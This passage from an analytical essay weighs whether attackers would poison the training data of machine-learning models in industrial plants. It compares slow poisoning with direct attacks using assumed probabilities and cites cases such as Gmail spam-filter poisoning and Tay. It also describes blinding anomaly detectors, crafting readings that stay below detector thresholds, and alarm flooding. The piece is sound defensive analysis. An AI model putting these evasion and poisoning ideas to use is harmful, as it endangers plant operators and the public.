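Allodi and colleagues tested this on data from the security company Symantec, covering attacks on more than a million computers over up to three years. When they compared successive attacks on similar systems, the second usually exploited the same flaw as the first. Half of the systems faced an attack on a new flaw only once the gap between attacks reached about 800 days. Allodi and Massacci (2015) put the working life of an exploit at two years in an earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*.

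One exception supports the theory. Attackers exploited two flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, which the model predicts should be rare. But the code for the second exploit was a rearrangement of the code for the first, so it took almost no extra work. This suggests that attackers avoid effort rather than novelty.

The evidence is limited to data collected in 2013 from ordinary computers rather than plants. It also excludes highly specialised groups that tailor attacks to a few valuable targets, and those groups are the most able to poison a plant's data. Skilled groups do take on new work when their old methods can't provide what they want. Sandworm reused the operators' own software for its 2015 and 2022 blackouts, but it built new malware in 2016.

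For everyone else, the theory fits industrial attacks well. The attackers who hit water systems in July 2026 did not need to invent anything. AI makes new tools easier to write, which should lead attackers to change methods sooner, but slow poisoning would still require new work at each plant.

### Where attackers have poisoned training data

Outside industry, people have poisoned training data when it was easy to do. Elie Bursztein, then head of anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter. They reported huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through.

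Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users quickly taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites Tay as a case of poisoning by ordinary people.

No case from 2025 or 2026 is as clear. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites about a third of the time. The network published millions of articles, apparently for machines to read. But a chatbot that searches the web can repeat an article without having been trained on it, so the test did not show that anyone had poisoned the training data.

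Raff and colleagues searched documented attacks on machine learning, mainly in a catalogue kept by MITRE, and found no real case of poisoning by an attacker with only partial or minimal knowledge of the model. They left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Tay, so their search suggests that sophisticated poisoning is rare but provides little evidence about crude poisoning. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, note that practitioners in an earlier survey had reported real cases of poisoning.

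The spammers and Tay's users had three advantages that an intruder in a plant would mostly lack.

| Target | Way in | Feedback | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's spam filter | Anyone with an account could report messages | A spammer could send a message to a test account | More spam delivered |
| Tay | Anyone on Twitter could talk to it | Tay replied in public | Amusement and attention |
| A plant's model | The attacker usually has to break in | None until the plant retrains, and often none after that | Depends on what the attacker wants |

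Some plants may train a model on data from outsiders, such as a supplier's laboratory results, readings from customers' meters or a contractor's maintenance reports. The people who provide those data could poison them without breaking in. An intruder who could read the detector's alerts would get some feedback on the attack.

A direct reward is the hardest motive to find. Spammers earned money from the messages that got through, but an outsider earns nothing by making a soft sensor less accurate. A supplier could profit if the plant used the sensor's estimate to value its deliveries.

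### A comparison with assumed numbers

Suppose an intruder wants to cause a particular kind of harm, already has the access that either route requires, and has a 5% chance of losing that access each month.

The slow route takes a year, which the intruder has a 54% chance of lasting. The model then has a 50% chance of learning the false data, and the resulting error has a 30% chance of getting past operators, fixed limits and safety equipment. The direct route takes a month, which the intruder has a 95% chance of lasting, and the commands have a 60% chance of working. The chances of success are

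slow: 0.54 × 0.50 × 0.30 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

direct: 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, or 57%.

An attacker should prefer poisoning only if its result is worth about seven times as much to them, even before counting the extra work. The 50%, 30% and 60% figures are guesses, so the table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

| Change | Slow route | Direct route | How many times as valuable the slow result must be |
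|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 57% | 7 |
| Poisoning takes three months | 13% | 57% | 4.4 |
| Poisoning takes three years | 2% | 57% | 24 |
| The model has a 90% chance of learning the false data | 15% | 57% | 3.9 |
| The error has a 90% chance of passing the safeguards | 24% | 57% | 2.3 |
| The direct attacker has a 50% chance of lasting the month | 8% | 30% | 3.7 |
| Direct commands have a 20% chance of working | 8% | 19% | 2.3 |
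| Direct commands have a 5% chance of working | 8% | 5% | 0.6 |

Improving any one of the three slow-route numbers never reverses the order, and neither does raising two of them to 100%. If the model always learned the false data and the error always passed the safeguards, poisoning would still succeed only 54% of the time, because the intruder has to last the year.

Either of two changes to the direct route would alone reverse the order. The chance that direct commands work would have to fall below about 8.5%, or the chance of lasting the month below about 14%. Strong, independent safety equipment might reduce the first chance that far if the attacker were trying to cause an explosion, but it would also stop a poisoned controller, so the slow route's 30% would fall too.

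The value of the result is more likely to favour poisoning. If a poisoned optimiser stays in use for three weeks, it causes more than ten times the total loss of a shifted set point that does the same daily damage but is corrected after two days. That would justify the slower attack, provided that nobody noticed the loss and that a direct change could not have stayed hidden as long.

### What each kind of attacker would gain

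Criminals usually want the victim to notice the attack and pay, and ransomware already achieves this. Their best use of poisoning would probably be extortion. A gang that had gained access to a plant's data historian could claim to have altered some of the training data and demand money to reveal which part. The plant might have to check years of records even if the gang had changed nothing, so the gang could profit without the skill that real poisoning requires. A plant with a trustworthy copy of its data could ignore the threat.

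Hacktivists have even less reason to wait, since they want publicity. They could reveal after a year that a company had been running its plant on false data, which would embarrass the company and might make the public doubt its other records. But a video of an open valve would get them attention the same day.

#### States preparing for war

A state that expects a war wants access that will still work when the war begins. ITPro's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* describes a University of Michigan model that compares the chance that a method of attack will remain available if the attacker uses it with the chance that it will remain available if the attacker doesn't. The attacker has to wait until the stakes are high, but not so long that somebody discovers the weakness. Poisoning puts the access at risk in peacetime, when the stakes are low.

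Poisoning makes the most sense here as a way to blind an anomaly detector before a direct attack. Suppose the attack has a 60% chance of success against a working detector and an 80% chance against a blinded one. If poisoning blinds the detector half the time, the attack's overall chance of success is 70%. Suppose also that the intruder's monthly risk of losing access is 2% while dormant and 5% while poisoning.

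| What the intruder does for a year before attacking | Chance of lasting the year | Chance that the attack works | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays dormant | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| Poisons the data all year | 54% | 70% | 38% |
| Stays dormant for nine months, then poisons for three | 71% | 70% | 50% |

Poisoning for the whole year makes success less likely. Poisoning only in the last three months before the war helps slightly, but the plant must retrain within that time and the attacker must know when the war will start. A state planning to start the war might know this, but one preparing to retaliate would not. The gain also disappears if an alert would come too late even without poisoning.

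#### States that want deniable economic harm

Slowly making an economy less efficient is the most plausible use of slow poisoning by an outsider. Maschmeyer concluded that cyber operations are most useful in "long-term, low-stakes competition between adversaries". In *A new and better quiet option?*, Maschmeyer (2023) distinguishes three strategies of subversion (manipulation, erosion and overthrow) and finds that cyber operations can carry out only erosion. Gradual economic damage of this kind would be erosion.

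Whether poisoning is worthwhile depends on how the victim reacts to discovering it. Suppose the harm is worth 100 to the attacking state, and the state would lose 80 if the victim retaliated for open sabotage. If the victim always retaliates, a direct attack gains 57 on average and loses 80, for an average loss of 23. Poisoning succeeds 8% of the time, and the victim catches the intruder 46% of the time if every loss of access means discovery. If the state also loses 80 when it is discovered, poisoning brings an average loss of about 29, and the state would do better to leave the plant alone.

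But the victim may regard an intruder who has not yet damaged anything as a spy. If discovery then means a loss of only 8, poisoning brings an average gain of about 4, while a direct attack still brings a loss. Poisoning can therefore be the best choice for a state that fears retaliation for sabotage but can tolerate being caught spying. The example assumes that nobody ever traces a successful poisoning back to the state.

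The gain may still be too small to justify the attack. If a plant spends $10 million a year on electricity and a poisoned optimiser wastes 2% of it, the plant loses $200,000 a year. With an 8% chance of success, the expected loss is about $16,000 for each year the model stays in use, which would hardly pay for a skilled team. Poisoning a model shared by a hundred such plants would raise the expected loss to $1.6 million a year. NotPetya took six months and cost Ukraine far more, but it was not secret.

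#### Insiders

Insiders come closest to having the spammers' advantages. They have access, they can see what the model does, and some of them benefit from false data, for example if a bonus depends on the plant's reported performance. Raff and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get hired to label the training data. A plant can make such an attack harder by having several people label the same data independently.

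An angry insider would more likely choose an attack that takes effect immediately. An insider who falsifies records to hide poor results would probably poison a model only by accident.

A state could also recruit an insider instead of breaking in. Ewbank (2025), reviewing Maschmeyer's later book *Subversion*, writes that cyber operations face greater constraints than traditional methods. An employee who enters false laboratory results would save the state much of the work of finding the data and keeping access to it. But the state would have to trust the employee, and the police can question an employee more easily than a hacker abroad.

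### The case for concern and the evidence from practice

*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is one of the fuller cases for worrying about machine learning in industrial attacks. Cary and Cebul argued that machine learning could help skilled attackers plan sabotage, degrade a process over a long period and hide from detectors, and that this might make such operations more attractive to states.

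Part of their evidence came from a water treatment testbed. Researchers trained a model of the process using only the data in its historian, then used an algorithm to try random combinations of settings on the model. They found 27 ways to make a tank overflow, and further tests showed that the attacks also worked on the real testbed. The testbed lacked offline mechanical protection that might have prevented the damage.

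Cary and Cebul therefore advised plants to protect their historians. Their concern was that an intruder could steal the data and use it to rehearse an attack, not that an intruder might falsify it. The advice is sound, but a plant that guarded only against theft could still leave its records open to tampering.

In other experiments, a generator learned to produce false sensor readings that stayed below a detector's alert threshold. On a water testbed, the false readings changed the quality of the treated water. On a gas pipeline testbed, they made a controller raise the pressure beyond safe limits. These attacks targeted models already in use, so the attackers did not have to wait for retraining. Cary and Cebul pointed out that a more sensitive detector might defeat the method, and that the attack affected only equipment under a single controller.

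They also described an easier way to defeat a detector. An attacker can make small changes to the data that set off many false alarms, until the staff ignore the alerts or make the detector less sensitive. This is more noticeable than poisoning, but the attacker quickly sees whether it is working. It also doesn't rely on the model's training, so the attacker doesn't need to know when the plant will retrain.

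Cary and Cebul did not expect these methods to spread widely. They thought that only states already able to attack industrial systems would benefit, and that some of those states would prefer attacks they could reuse at other sites.

Two years later, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics against machine learning. A gradient shows how a model's output changes when its input changes slightly, and many academic attacks use it to find the most effective change. Apruzzese and colleagues found no incident involving such methods in a public database of AI failures. They also examined roughly 9,000 phishing pages that had confused a security company's detector in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and some of the others used tricks known for decades.

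In a contest to get past a phishing detector, the teams that finished first and third also relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of calculating the best change. Apruzzese and colleagues did not claim that this evidence settles whether real attackers compute gradients, writing, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Most of this evidence is about evasion rather than poisoning. It also comes from settings where attackers can try again within minutes, which should favour simple methods. Attackers have fewer chances to experiment in a plant, so they might have more reason to calculate an attack in advance. But that requires knowledge of the model that few intruders would have.

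Later work mostly agrees. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI and found that research on poisoning often assumes attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. They still considered the attack relevant, because some versions require altering only a little of it. Ozbek and colleagues' contamination tests support that caution. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024) lists practitioners' reasons for dismissing evasion, including doubt that anyone would attack and control over access to their data, which is a good reason only if the control works.

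*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. It bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so it adds little independent support.

Raff and colleagues rated poisoning attacks on an average company as unrealistic or impractical, depending on how much the attacker knows. They based the ratings on their own judgement and allow that a particular company may face a more realistic threat. They argue mainly that a well-informed attacker usually has an easier way to do the same harm. For example, altering a medical scan so that an AI misreads it takes more effort than altering the patient's record.

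These findings are compatible with Cary and Cebul's concern, which was about what a few advanced states could do. The later researchers mostly studied what attackers commonly do, and a method that is rare overall can still suit one well-funded group with an unusual aim. But none of this work documents such a group poisoning a plant's data.

### Protections worth having either way

Plant operators can justify several protections without estimating how likely poisoning is. Taking controllers off the open internet and replacing default passwords block the easiest direct attacks. Independent safety equipment limits the damage from both direct attacks and poisoning.

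Cary and Cebul recommended teams that actively search industrial networks for intruders, because attackers need so long to study those networks. Such searches would hurt poisoners more than direct attackers. If a team raised the monthly risk of discovery from 5% to 10%, an intruder's chance of lasting a year would fall from 54% to 28%, but the chance of lasting a month would fall only from 95% to 90%.

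Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing the training data, which reveals any later change to a signed record. An intruder could then falsify only new data, and the plant could go back to a version from before the attack. Signatures don't help if the sensor sends a false value or if the intruder controls the computer that signs the records. A plant therefore also needs to compare some readings with an independent instrument. These measures would also catch faulty sensors and careless file merging, which are probably more common than poisoning.

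Replacing a model with one that resists manipulation is harder to justify. Raff and colleagues give a rule for this choice, developed for evasion. If the ordinary model has accuracy *A* and attacks make up a share *p* of the cases it judges, the resistant model is worth having only if it loses less than *pA* in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of cases, it must lose less than 0.95 percentage points. The rule leaves out the cost of building the model and assumes that all errors are equally harmful. A plant where one missed attack could destroy equipment could accept a larger loss of accuracy.
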